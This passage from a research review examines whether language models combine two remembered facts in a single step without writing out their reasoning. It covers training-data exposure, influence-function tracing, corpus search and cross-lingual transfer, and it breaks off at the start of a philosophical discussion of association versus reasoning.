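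Scale might also reduce the need for exposure. A large model trained on thousands of documents that state a fact may store it in several places, including layers high enough for a second hop. The redundant recall seen in eight-billion-parameter models fits this idea. But Karmim and colleagues found no improvement between 124 million and 774 million parameters, and Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in larger versions of their model. Neither experiment tested a model close to the size of a commercial one.

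Plain repetition of names may help as well. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified transformer, two-hop reasoning appears when the training data includes examples that map an entity to itself, called identity bridges. Without them it can't appear, even if the model learns both single facts. Learning to map Otto to Otto pulls the model's representation of "Mara's teacher" towards its representation of Otto, so the model can use what it has learned about Otto. Ordinary text often repeats names, so it may provide similar practice. This probably isn't enough, since *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found that identity examples stopped being sufficient as the data became more complex. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights then recovered much of the lost performance.

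Developers have also begun to include worked reasoning in earlier stages of training, as *Physics of Language Models* recommends. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite the open models Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Nano as examples in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*. In their experiments, every fact appeared alone in the training data, but only some appeared in worked chains. Training a small transformer on a mixture of single facts and chains prepared it better for chains that included the missing facts than training on either alone.

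However, those chains spelled out every step, as most reasoning data does. Karmim and colleagues' results suggest that naming the bridge entity every time does not improve latent answers by itself, but it raised the score from 54% to 68% when the model was also trained on prose that left the name out. Reasoning data may therefore help most when combined with text that skips steps.

Looping could partly explain Astra's results, if the reports about its design are right. It can't explain the results for Claude and Gemini unless those models loop too.

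Of these explanations, compositional exposure has the best support, because it accounts for both successes and failures, and because Ye and colleagues could prevent chaining for chosen facts by withholding that exposure. But they worked in a toy world. An equivalent test on a realistic model would require removing every two-hop use of certain facts from a large collection of text, keeping the single statements of those facts, and training from scratch. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that one training run of an eight-billion-parameter model costs roughly $100,000, and a model of that size might be too small to chain the facts even with compositional exposure.

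## Which training documents lie behind an answer?

Researchers can train a small model from scratch to find out what kinds of text can teach it to chain facts, but they can't retrain a large model for every answer they want to explain. Instead, they can trace an answer back to the training documents that made it likely. Suppose a model correctly names Donald Trump as the head of state of Jerry Rivers's country. If it chained the facts, it learned from some documents that Rivers is American and from others that Trump is president, and it didn't need one that mentions both men. Tracing an answer this way requires access to the training data, so, as Karmim and colleagues note, nobody can diagnose a failed two-hop answer while the developer keeps that data secret.

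### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted for slightly more in training. The direct way to find out is to add a copy of the document, train the model again and compare, but that takes a training run for every document. The estimate needs only the finished model:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L.

Here *f* is the logarithm of the answer's probability, and *L* is the model's loss on the document, which is high when the model predicts the document's words badly. The gradient, ∇, lists how much a quantity changes with each of the model's weights. The Hessian, *H*, describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set, which is how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The product −H⁻¹ · ∇L is the shift in the weights that extra emphasis on the document would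 cause, and ∇f converts that shift into a change in the answer's log-probability. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

A model with a single weight, *w*, shows how the estimate works. Suppose training minimises the average of ½(w − x)² over the numbers 2, 4 and 6, which sets *w* to their mean, 4. Now add the number 10. At w = 4, the slope of its loss is 4 − 10 = −6 and the curvature is 1, so *w* should start to move at a rate of 6 per unit of weight given to the new number. That number has a third of the combined weight of the original three, so the predicted move is 6 ÷ 3 = 2. Retraining would give a mean of 5.5, a move of only 1.5. The estimate is too large because it uses the initial rate for the whole move. In this example, the error would be negligible if the new number were one of millions.

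Language models need much cruder approximations, because the Hessian of a model with seven billion weights has about 49 billion billion entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion weights. It treats the layers as independent of each other and, within each layer, the incoming signals as unrelated to the corrections that training sends back. They scored only the MLP weights and treated attention as fixed.

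The formula also assumes that training reached the lowest possible loss, which developers of large models rarely attempt. Adding a constant to the curvature keeps the calculation stable, but the score then describes a small adjustment to the finished model instead of a new training run. Grosse and colleagues therefore expected influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits and large reorganisations of a model's representations. In small models, chaining seems to emerge through such a reorganisation, long after the model has memorised its facts. Influence scores may therefore identify the documents that supplied the facts but miss those that taught the model to join them.

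### Facts come from particular documents, methods from many

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to compare how models recall facts with how they do simple mathematics. They studied two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Ranking the whole training set for one question would have taken about as much computation as the original training, so they sampled five million documents of 512 tokens each, spread evenly over the training run.

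Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as ones asking for the name and height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model did two-step sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. For mathematical questions, they also counted an answer as found if separate documents contained its steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

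| Questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

The larger model probably has a lower factual score because it was asked more obscure questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. Missing documents don't explain the low mathematical scores as easily. In a random part of the sample, Ruis and colleagues found documents containing steps for 13 of the 20 two-step sums, but those documents had not ranked in the top 500.

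The influential documents for mathematics questions tended to show a method. For all 20 slope questions put to the larger model, the 100 most influential documents included a document that explained how to calculate a slope, in equations or code. One page on the order of arithmetic operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 two-step sums.

To measure this sharing, Ruis and colleagues correlated the scores of all five million documents between pairs of questions. In the smaller model, the correlation averaged 0.32 between two slope questions and 0.06 between two factual questions. It was only 0.05 between a slope question and an imitation slope question that included the answer, so a shared topic can't explain the 0.32. The result was weaker for linear equations, where only 34 of the 190 pairs correlated more strongly than the best match with a different kind of question, and they attributed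 most of that correlation to superficial similarities.

Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models retrieved facts from particular documents but drew on many documents for a general method of calculation. The influence scores do have some causal meaning. When the team fine-tuned a model on 8,000 reading questions and then retrained it without the 2,000 most influential, its accuracy was 38%, against 57% after removing 2,000 at random. But across the 36 questions that both Cohere models answered, their document scores had an average correlation of only 0.02, although both had trained on the same data. The team suggests that the larger model relies on different documents, though noise in the estimates could produce the same result.

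This evidence covers two models from 2024, and it doesn't settle how any model answers an indirect question in one pass. For the mathematical questions, the models wrote out their steps, and the influence scores covered those steps. None of the factual questions required chaining two facts.

### Later tests of the method

Some later work extends the approach. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) shows that sampling is avoidable at moderate size by scoring all 365 million passages in a training set, for models of up to eight billion parameters. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to training on worked solutions, and found that hard mathematics problems and easy coding tasks contributed most to reasoning in both subjects. Like Ruis and colleagues' study, it concerns reasoning that models write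 out.

Two studies from late 2026 tested whether influence scores find the right documents, and their results are a reason for caution. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the value a certain function always returns, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. When each fact appeared in one document, EK-FAC ranked that document first 70% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, only 45% of those documents ranked in the top 50. Adding documents that resembled the question but concerned another function lowered EK-FAC's score further. On a second task, which taught rules for sorting objects by their properties, no influence method found more than 32% of the sources.

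Yu and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the loss. If a model gives the next word a probability *p*, the usual gradient is

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log(p ÷ (1 − p))).

When *p* is 0.99, the factor in front is 0.01, so a statement the model has learned well contributes almost nothing to the score. Averaging over a long document shrinks that contribution further. Dropping the factor and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

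Ruis and colleagues used the usual loss. A model probably predicts a sum such as 7 − 4 = 3 with near certainty, so documents containing it could have scored low even if the model had learned the sum from them. That may explain part of the difference between mathematics and facts, although documents giving the height of Mount Everest, which is also familiar, did rank near the top.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked the method in *Under the Influence* by training one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that supported certain facts. The first model learned 261 of these facts that the second didn't, so the missing sentences must have mattered. Yet when the researchers ranked sentences by their influence on each fact, only 19% of the top ten named both entities, such as Paris and France. Another 66% named just one. Some of the rest expressed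 only the relation, such as "capital of", and named neither entity.

Those sentences aren't necessarily errors, because a model may learn which answers are likely from texts that mention only one of the names. But they weaken the idea that influential documents are the ones that state the fact. Short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked high, which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to how they scaled the scores. Their models were far smaller than Cohere's, and larger models may draw on more relevant text.

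### Searching the training text

A simpler approach is to search an open training corpus without using the model. For the Rivers question, a researcher lists the names texts use for Rivers and Trump, retrieves every document that mentions both men, and reads them to see whether any links the two. Searching the same way for Rivers with the United States, and for the United States with Trump, finds the documents behind each hop. Researchers already filter test questions by whether such pairs occur together, but this approach uses the documents themselves as evidence.

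Existing tools make parts of this search easy. *LMEnt* (2025) retrieves the training passages that mention a given entity. *OLMoTrace* (2025) searches trillions of training tokens in real time for passages that match a model's output word for word, so it misses paraphrases.

In Yu and colleagues' tests, a standard word-search formula called BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the question, usually did better than the influence methods. This was partly because the invented function names appeared in few other documents. *DATE-LM* (2025) criticizes earlier tests on similar grounds, since their correct documents often shared wording with the questions.

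The main weakness of searching for pairs is that a model can learn a fact from documents that don't contain both names. *Rewriting History* (2025) took facts that models had learned between two saved stages of training, removed the documents that named both entities, and repeated that stretch of training. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. Only removing every mention of the entities stopped the learning completely. So if a search finds no document with both Rivers and Trump, a stored link between them is unlikely but still possible.

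### What a chain should leave behind

If the model answered by chaining facts, a search of its training data should find documents for each fact in the chain but none that connects the question's subject to the answer. The documents with the highest influence scores should follow the same pattern.

| How the model reached "Trump" | Search of the training text | Most influential documents |
|---|---|---|
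| Chaining | Some documents state each hop, and none links Rivers with Trump | Some state that Rivers is American, others that Trump is president |
| A stored link | At least one document links Rivers with Trump | Those that link the two men |
| A guess | Nothing about Rivers is needed | Those about Trump or heads of state, with or without Rivers |

No study appears to have applied influence functions to two-hop factual questions that a model answers without written steps. The closest study, *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), measures how much each of two documents contributes to a two-hop answer, but the documents are in the prompt.

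The hardest part of the pattern to establish is the absence of a joining document. Suppose a sample contains one in every 1,000 training documents, and 100 documents state each hop. The sample has a 9.5% chance of including a document for a given hop, and a less than 1% chance of including one for both. If a single document linked Rivers with Trump, the sample would miss it 99.9% of the time. Even with the whole corpus, Sindlinger and colleagues' results suggest that most of the top documents would name only one entity, so the list might look like evidence of a chain whether or not the model had chained the facts.

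Documents about the first hop are more informative. A page that gives Rivers's nationality and never mentions Trump has no obvious way to contribute to the answer "Trump" except by linking Rivers to the United States. If such pages scored well above pages that mention Rivers without his nationality, the model probably used his nationality to answer. Researchers could also check whether the same pages influenced the model's answer to a separate question about Rivers's country.

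Word order complicates the comparison between influence scores and search results. Grosse and colleagues found that a training text had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. So "The head of state of the United States is Donald Trump" might score high and "Donald Trump is the head of state of the United States" close to zero, although a search would count both.

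### Why influence scores can't prove a chain

Even perfect scores would show only which documents changed the answer's probability, not how the model combined what it had learned. As in the earlier Dallas example, separate associations with "Rivers" and "head of state" could together make Trump the most likely answer without an ordered chain. Those associations would come from much the same documents as the two hops would. To tell the associations from a chain, researchers still need to look inside the model, for example by replacing its representation of the United States with one of France.

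A chain may also depend on documents that concern neither hop. Worked chains similarly helped Huang and colleagues' models with facts the chains left out. A page about the head of state of another musician's country could have helped by teaching the model how to join such facts. If that page scored high, it would look irrelevant to anyone searching for Rivers or Trump.

A single document that states both facts is also ambiguous, because a model trained on it may have chained the facts or learned a direct link between the starting entity and the answer.

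Retraining the model without the documents that give Rivers's nationality would provide stronger evidence. If the retrained model did not learn his nationality, it would still answer "Trump" with a stored link between the two, but if it relied on the chain, it would have no basis for choosing Trump over other heads of state. Removing only that fact would be difficult. In *Rewriting History*, learning stopped completely only when the researchers removed every mention of the entities, and removing every mention of Rivers would also erase any stored link between him and Trump.

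## Do models chain facts across languages?

A direct link between two names is much less likely if the documents behind the two facts are in different languages. Suppose a model learned only from Persian pages that a certain poet came from Armenia, and only from English pages that Armenia's currency is the dram. Few documents would contain both the poet's name and the word "dram", and even "Armenia" would be written differently in the two sets of pages. To name the currency of the poet's country, the model would need some representation of Armenia that both languages share, because it couldn't depend on words that occur together. Separate associations might still add up to the answer, but they would also have to cross from one language to the other.

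Three abilities are easy to confuse. A model may be able to use a fact in a language other than the one it was learned in. It may also be able to join two facts it learned in different languages. And it may go through the same internal steps whatever language the question is in. A model could have the last ability without the others, for instance if it learned every fact separately in Korean and in English but joined facts the same way in each language.

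### Facts learned in one language and needed in another

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on equal amounts of text in two languages. They added 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in every combination. For English and Arabic, they then fitted the formula

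English accuracy = α + β₁ × (English exposures) + β₂ × (Arabic exposures).

The ratio β₂ ÷ β₁ measures how much an Arabic exposure helps the model answer a question in English, relative to an English exposure. It would be 100% if both helped equally.

The ratio, averaged over both directions, was 0.9% for a model with 360 million parameters. This means that seeing a fact 1,000 times in one language helped the model in the other language about as much as seeing it nine times in that other language. The ratio was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for a model with seven billion parameters. A straight line is a crude fit because models learn more from early exposures than from later ones, but the gap is far too large to be explained by that.

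Differences in grammar don't seem to be the cause. Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that every token had a different number in each copy, so "bicycle" in one copy shared no tokens with "bicycle" in the other. The ratio was −2.6%, which amounts to no sharing, and a seven-billion-parameter model did no better. When the researchers forced matching tokens to share half their input representation, the ratio rose to 82.7%, but sharing a fifth gave only 8.6%.

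These results suggest that models will have trouble chaining facts across languages, because they have to treat two different strings of tokens as the same bridge entity. They may have less trouble when the languages spell names alike. Arabic and Russian use different alphabets from English, so these results may exaggerate the difficulty for a pair such as English and French.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* reached a similar conclusion by removing facts instead of adding them. The researchers trained a small English model further on Persian text. In the strictest version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of the test facts. Most of the facts that the model could recall in English were then unavailable in Persian.

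The model had to choose among five answers, and its apparent success depended on what the wrong answers were. If the options for a Persian poet's birthplace are one Iranian city and four foreign ones, a model can choose correctly from the poet's name alone. Scores were much lower when the researchers used other Iranian cities as the wrong answers. Facts about people and places that English text rarely mentions hardly transferred, so the Armenian poet would be a difficult case.

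Both studies used models far smaller than commercial ones. In the work on contaminated benchmarks, larger models already trained on several languages did carry over material from translated test questions, though they had often been trained intensively on those questions.

Transfer is also incomplete in ordinary multilingual models. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave the three-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 the same multiple-choice knowledge questions in 15 languages. The model answered 48% correctly on average. When it was right in one language, it was right in another 66% of the time, compared with the roughly 48% expected if its successes in different languages were unrelated. Transfer could explain the difference, but so could some questions being easier than others in every language.

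### Two documents in two languages

A researcher can test whether a model joins facts across languages by putting both facts in the prompt, so that it doesn't matter where the model learned them. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, first posted in January 2026, did this with pairs of documents. One question is which government position the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* held. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second says that Temple served as chief of protocol.

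The researchers discarded every question that their models could answer with either document missing. That left 803 two-hop questions, which they translated from English into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. They scored answers by the words they shared with the correct one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the model's words that are correct, and recall is the share of the words in the correct answer that the model produced. If the correct answer is "chief of protocol" and the model outputs "protocol", precision is 1, recall is ⅓ and F1 is 0.5, or 50 points.

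These are the scores for Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters:

| Bridging document | Answer document | Average, five question languages | English questions | Chinese questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language as question | Same | 44.9 | 56.1 | 32.3 |
| Different | Same | 45.2 | 55.5 | 35.4 |
| Same | Different | 42.1 | 48.6 | 36.1 |
| Different | Different | 43.0 | 48.2 | 40.3 |

Gemma could evidently link documents in different languages, though it performed modestly worse on average. For Chinese questions, it did better when both documents were in other languages.

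Changing the language of the bridging document lowered scores by an average of 0.83 points across all the models tested, while changing the language of the answer document lowered them by 8.49. The second drop ranged from 2.79 points for Gemma to 13.43 for Aya-Expanse, a multilingual model with eight billion parameters.

The second hop may seem harder because the model has to write out the answer. If the answer document is in French and the question is in English, the model must also translate. It never has to write "Shirley Temple", the name that links the two documents. A correct answer in different words or in the wrong language loses points even if the model joined the facts correctly. As this explanation would predict, scores were higher when the question's language shared more vocabulary with the answer document's language, and the bridging document's language made little difference.

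The researchers favour failed reasoning as the explanation. They had another language model classify 2,500 of Gemma's answers, and most of the errors were factual mistakes or imprecise answers, though replies in the wrong language became more common for Arabic, Chinese and Russian questions. This check covers only Gemma, which had the smallest loss, so it can't explain why Aya-Expanse lost 13 points.

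The researchers also asked about each hop separately. With documents in mixed languages, Gemma sometimes failed the question about the bridge entity even when it had answered the full question correctly. The failure rate in these cases was highest for Chinese questions, at 33%. It was 25% for Arabic and 12% for English, compared with 10% and 7% when everything was in one language.

Two further tests make it less likely that Gemma found Shirley Temple's job by a shortcut when it couldn't name her. In the first, the researchers deleted words from the prompt to see which ones supported the correct answer, and the bridging document accounted for at least a third of the effect. In the second, they inserted extra documents between the two relevant ones. Gemma's scores fell further when the extra documents were on topics similar to the bridging document than when they were unrelated. So Gemma was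 using the bridging document in some way. It may have been able to follow a reference to Temple without being able to write her name in Chinese, as the scoring required.

Cases where Gemma failed in the opposite way, answering both separate questions correctly but the combined question wrongly, are more informative about how well it joins facts. They made up 18% of its wrong answers to Chinese questions when all the text was Chinese, but only 8% when the documents were in mixed languages. The share also fell for English, French and Arabic, and rose only for Russian, from 3% to 5%. Mixing languages therefore seems to make individual documents harder to use, but not to make their facts much harder to combine.

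Mixing languages lowered scores more on longer chains. With English questions, Gemma lost 5.3 points at two hops, 5.6 at three and 9.6 at four. The prompt supplied the facts in all these tests, so success doesn't show that a model could connect the Armenian poet with the dram from memory.

### Unwritten reasoning in eleven languages

Reasoning models usually write out their steps, but they may reach the answer before they finish writing. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (January 2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested whether this happens equally in 11 languages. They gave three models 250 school mathematics problems, cut off the written reasoning at different points and made the models answer immediately.

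A model can simply copy an answer that is already in the visible text, so the researchers discounted those cases. If *a* is the model's accuracy when it sees a fraction *r* of its reasoning, and *g* is the share of its correct answers that already appear in that visible part, the score is

∫₀¹ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr.

If the model is right 60% of the time at some point, and a quarter of those answers are already visible, that point contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

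| Model size | English | Chinese | Japanese | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 32 billion | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The larger model scored higher in every language, but scores in Swahili and Telugu, which have much less training text, were still well below the rest. On competition problems, scores fell almost to zero, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored only 0.06 in English.

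The differences between languages were smaller inside the models. Liu, Zhao and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the correct answer's rank from layer to layer and found a similar pattern in all 11 languages. This suggests that the models process the problems in much the same way even in languages where they succeed less often, although different computations could produce a similar rise in rank.

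Some of the answers were memorised. The researchers took problems that a model could solve without written reasoning and changed one number in each. For about a third of the edited problems, at least one of the model's ten attempts without written reasoning still gave the old answer, although about a tenth of the edits had not changed the correct answer. The model had little trouble with most reworded problems, so memory is unlikely to explain everything.

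These are arithmetic problems whose numbers are given in the prompt, and a partly visible solution may already contain most of the steps. They show that the computation a model does without writing it out can be weaker in some languages, but they don't involve chaining recalled facts.

### The same concepts under different words

Lindsey and colleagues looked directly for shared steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and drew an attribution graph for each. In all three, one group of features represented smallness and another represented opposites. Together they raised the probability of a word for "large". A separate group represented the language of the question, so the model answered in that language.

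Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to survive pruning in all three graphs. The model therefore used much the same concepts in each language, though their influence differed.

The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. Haiku answered the French prompt with a French synonym of "small" and the Chinese prompt with a Chinese one. Replacing "small" with "hot" likewise produced the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language. Changing the language features changed only the language of the answer. The synonym swap used six times the features' normal strength, but it began to work at about four times in every language, which suggests that the mechanism is similar in each.

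This is good evidence for shared concepts and a shared operation, but not for a two-hop chain, because finding the opposite of "small" involves no bridge entity. Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas sentence only in English. A Chinese version might well use the same Texas features, but they didn't test that.

They also compared the features active in paragraphs with those active in translations of the same paragraphs. The features overlapped most in the middle layers, and they overlapped more in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes the same pattern in other models, where representations start out specific to a language, converge in the middle layers and separate again before the output.

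### Do models pass through English?

If the middle layers share concepts, those concepts may be English ones. Researchers who apply the logit lens to a model processing another language often find English words in the middle layers. Lim and colleagues compared how strongly those layers favoured an answer in the prompt's language and the same answer in English. The smaller Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models favoured English, while larger ones moved towards the prompt's language. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the prompt's language was ahead of English from layer 22 onward.

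They also pushed the models towards English. For each language, they averaged the difference between the hidden states for matching questions and added it to the state at the end of the prompt:

h′ = h + γ × mean(h_English − h_other).

A positive γ moves the state towards English. This made answers more consistent across languages and improved the accuracy of the smaller models, while a negative γ made both worse. So the English direction affects the answer. But moving the state in that direction might also move it towards concepts that all the languages share, so the result doesn't show that the model translates the question into English.

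The logit lens can't easily distinguish an English word from a concept shared across languages, because it depends on a state's connections to output words. In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that multilingual features had stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages, which depended more on language-specific features. The lens would therefore tend to show "large" even for a concept that English shares equally with French and Chinese.

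A better test is to leave English out of the training data. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and found the same kind of shared space in those trained without English. The shared space evidently doesn't depend on English, though English can become its default output when most of the training text is in English.

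*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) reports that units shared between languages are more important in newer generations of models. Lim and colleagues found that larger models drift towards the language of the prompt. Both findings could be true even though they seem to conflict, because the first study compares generations and the second compares sizes, and a model could have more shared units while also representing each language more distinctly.

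### Shared routes for two-hop questions

Two studies from 2026 looked for steps that are the same across languages when a model answers two-hop factual questions from memory. Both adapted Biran and colleagues' 82,020 questions to several languages. *Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The model answered 23% of the test questions in English, 20% in Italian, 10% in Japanese and 9% in Hebrew.

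When asked for the capital of the country of which the actress Anna Faris is a citizen, the model answered "Washington" in English and "Toronto" in Italian. Sun and colleagues traced the Italian error to attention heads that picked out information about Canada instead of the United States. When they strengthened the units for "America" and suppressed those for "Canada", the model answered "Washington" in Italian too. But picking the wrong country can't fully explain the error, since Toronto isn't the capital of Canada.

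Seven of the ten most important attention heads were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model stores facts in a form common to all languages and fails because these shared heads misdirect the information. They then trained only the 40 most important heads, using 2,000 Japanese questions. Accuracy doubled in Japanese and rose by 3.3 percentage points on average across eight languages.

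However, training the 100 lowest-ranked heads, which should have mattered least, raised the average by 2.2 points, about two thirds of the gain from training the 40 heads. The improvement in other languages is evidence that the model shares something between them, but only weak evidence that the 40 heads were the faulty part.

*Bridge Routing Heads* (October 2026) reached a different conclusion about the heads. It tested two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers kept a question in a given language only if the model knew both individual facts in that language and failed the shortened versions of the question in all five languages.

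Their counts allow a comparison of how often the models answered the two-hop question when they knew both facts:

| Model | English | Korean | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35% | 35% | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41% | 27% | 30% | 33% | 25% |

The language made little difference for Llama. Some of the large gaps in raw accuracy may therefore come from missing facts rather than an inability to join them. The question sets differ between languages, so small differences in the table mean little.

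The researchers looked for attention heads that carry the bridge entity towards the answer. They scored each head by its importance in three tasks:

score = z(first hop) + z(two hops) − z(second hop),

where *z* puts the three measures on the same scale. The last task names the bridge entity outright, so subtracting it lowers the score of heads that matter even when no chaining is necessary.

The researchers formed a general pool from the heads that scored highly in all five languages, keeping only those that proved to affect the answer in a further check. This left 70 of Llama's 5,120 heads and 42 of Qwen's. They then set the general candidates aside and looked for the best remaining heads in each language except English. These language-specific pools had 8 to 31 heads in Llama and 28 to 87 in Qwen.

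To test what each pool does, the researchers replaced the output of every head in it with that head's average output. Doing this to the general pool typically cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of two to eight, while doing it to random heads had almost no effect. The language-specific pools mattered much less than the general pool in Llama. They mattered more in Qwen, where the Chinese pool had nearly as large an effect as the general one.

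### How separate are the language-specific heads?

The language-specific pools barely overlapped. The number of heads in both pools divided by the number in either averaged 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen. The researchers describe the circuits for different languages as highly isolated.

Those figures are low partly because of how the researchers chose the heads. They had already removed the ones that all five languages share. In Llama, the Korean pool has 8 heads and the Chinese pool has 11, with none in common, so their overlap is zero. Adding the 70 general heads to both gives

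70 ÷ (70 + 8 + 11) = 0.79.

This somewhat overstates the sharing, because the language-specific heads had to pass an additional Patchscopes test that the general heads did not. Without that test, the Korean and Chinese pools would have 114 and 115 heads, and the overlap would be at least 70 ÷ 299 = 0.23. Both figures are well above zero. The result also fits better with the 70% that Sun and colleagues calculated without removing the shared heads.

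The measure also understates sharing between pools of unequal size. In Qwen, the Korean pool has 87 heads and the Chinese pool has 38. Their overlap of 0.097 means they share about 11 heads, which is 29% of the Chinese pool. Two random pools of those sizes would share fewer than one head.

### Can stronger shared heads repair a failure?

The researchers also doubled the output of the general heads on questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language. This corrected 37% to 52% of the failures in Llama, with the best result in Japanese, and 12% to 35% in Qwen. Doubling the output of random heads corrected about 10% in Llama and 5% in Qwen. The general heads therefore help the models use facts in several languages, and some failures don't come from missing knowledge.

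Llama failed 4,692 Japanese questions for which it could recall both facts, and it had answered only 420 of these correctly in English. The highest figure, 51.7%, is the share of those 420 that the change corrected, which is about 217 questions, or 5% of all the failures. After the change, Llama also got wrong about 10% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and Qwen got wrong about 13%.

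It's also unclear what the intervention repairs. The researchers suggest that when the models fail, they give the shared heads too little weight. But the strength of those heads' output differed by only about 1% between failures and successes. The heads' output may instead carry the wrong information, or point in a slightly wrong direction, and doubling it may compensate.

The starting entity stayed in English in every version of a question. A Korean question, for example, contained the name "Stephen Harper" in Latin letters. All five versions therefore began the chain from the same tokens, and heads could look multilingual because they respond to an English name. When the researchers put the names into each language and selected the heads again, they recovered about 70% of the original general candidates in both models, so most of the pool doesn't depend on English names. But this check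 covered only the choice of heads. The repair rates come from questions with the names in English, and might be lower for a question written entirely in Korean.

### Joining facts learned in different languages

There is the least evidence about cases like the Armenian poet, where a model learns each fact in a different language and has to combine them without writing out the steps. Llama may have learned Stephen Harper's citizenship from English pages and Canada's capital from Korean ones, but its training data probably included both facts in both languages, and nobody outside Meta can check. Gaber and colleagues controlled the language of each fact, but they asked only about single facts and put the mixed-language documents in the prompt.

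To test whether a model chains facts across languages, it would be fairer to pair an invented fact with a familiar one, as Balesni and colleagues did in their test with Nadia and Scala, than to teach the model two invented facts in two languages. The models they fine-tuned failed to combine two invented facts even when both were in English, so a failure across languages would be hard to interpret.

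Researchers could teach the model Nadia's favourite programming language only in Arabic, with both names in Arabic letters, then ask in English who created that language. They would need neutral sentences that introduce her name in both alphabets, or the model might not recognise her. The study of Persian used similar sentences to keep a name familiar while hiding the facts about it.

A test would first have to measure how often the model recalls the single fact. Suppose the model recalls Nadia's favourite language in English 30% of the time, and joins 30% of the pairs it recalls when all its training is in English. It should then answer about 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the two-hop questions. A score near 9% would mean that the change of language affects only recall. A much lower score would mean that it also makes the facts harder to join, perhaps because the model learns a representation of Scala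 from the Arabic text that it can't use in the second hop.

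## What separates reasoning from association?

The word "salt" makes many people think of pepper. Someone who remembers that it rained last night may conclude that the streets are wet. One thought leads to another in both cases, but most philosophers would count only the second as reasoning, though they disagree about why.

### Association

David Hume held that ideas are copies of earlier experiences, and that experience also determines which ideas follow which. He named resemblance, closeness in time or place, and cause and effect as the three relations that can link ideas. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind* traces the interest in sequences of ideas back to Thomas Hobbes and his account of "mental discourse". Later associationists often relied mainly on how frequently two things had occurred together. According to Mandelbaum and Millière's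 *Associationist Theories of Thought* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025), these theories share the view that past experience links two ideas, and that one then tends to bring the other to mind directly, with no computation in between.

Two things occurring together isn't always enough to link them. In a 1969 experiment, rats that had already learned to expect a shock after a light didn't learn that a sound, always presented with the light, also predicted the shock. Psychologists explain this by supposing that animals learn from surprise, and the rats already expected the shock when they saw the light.

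An associative link is a fact about the thinker and doesn't represent how the two things are related. Someone who thinks of green whenever she thinks of toucans has an association. If she thinks that a particular toucan is green, she has a thought that can be true or false, because it attributes a colour to a bird. An association between "Romeo" and "Juliet" also doesn't distinguish Romeo loving Juliet from Juliet loving Romeo.

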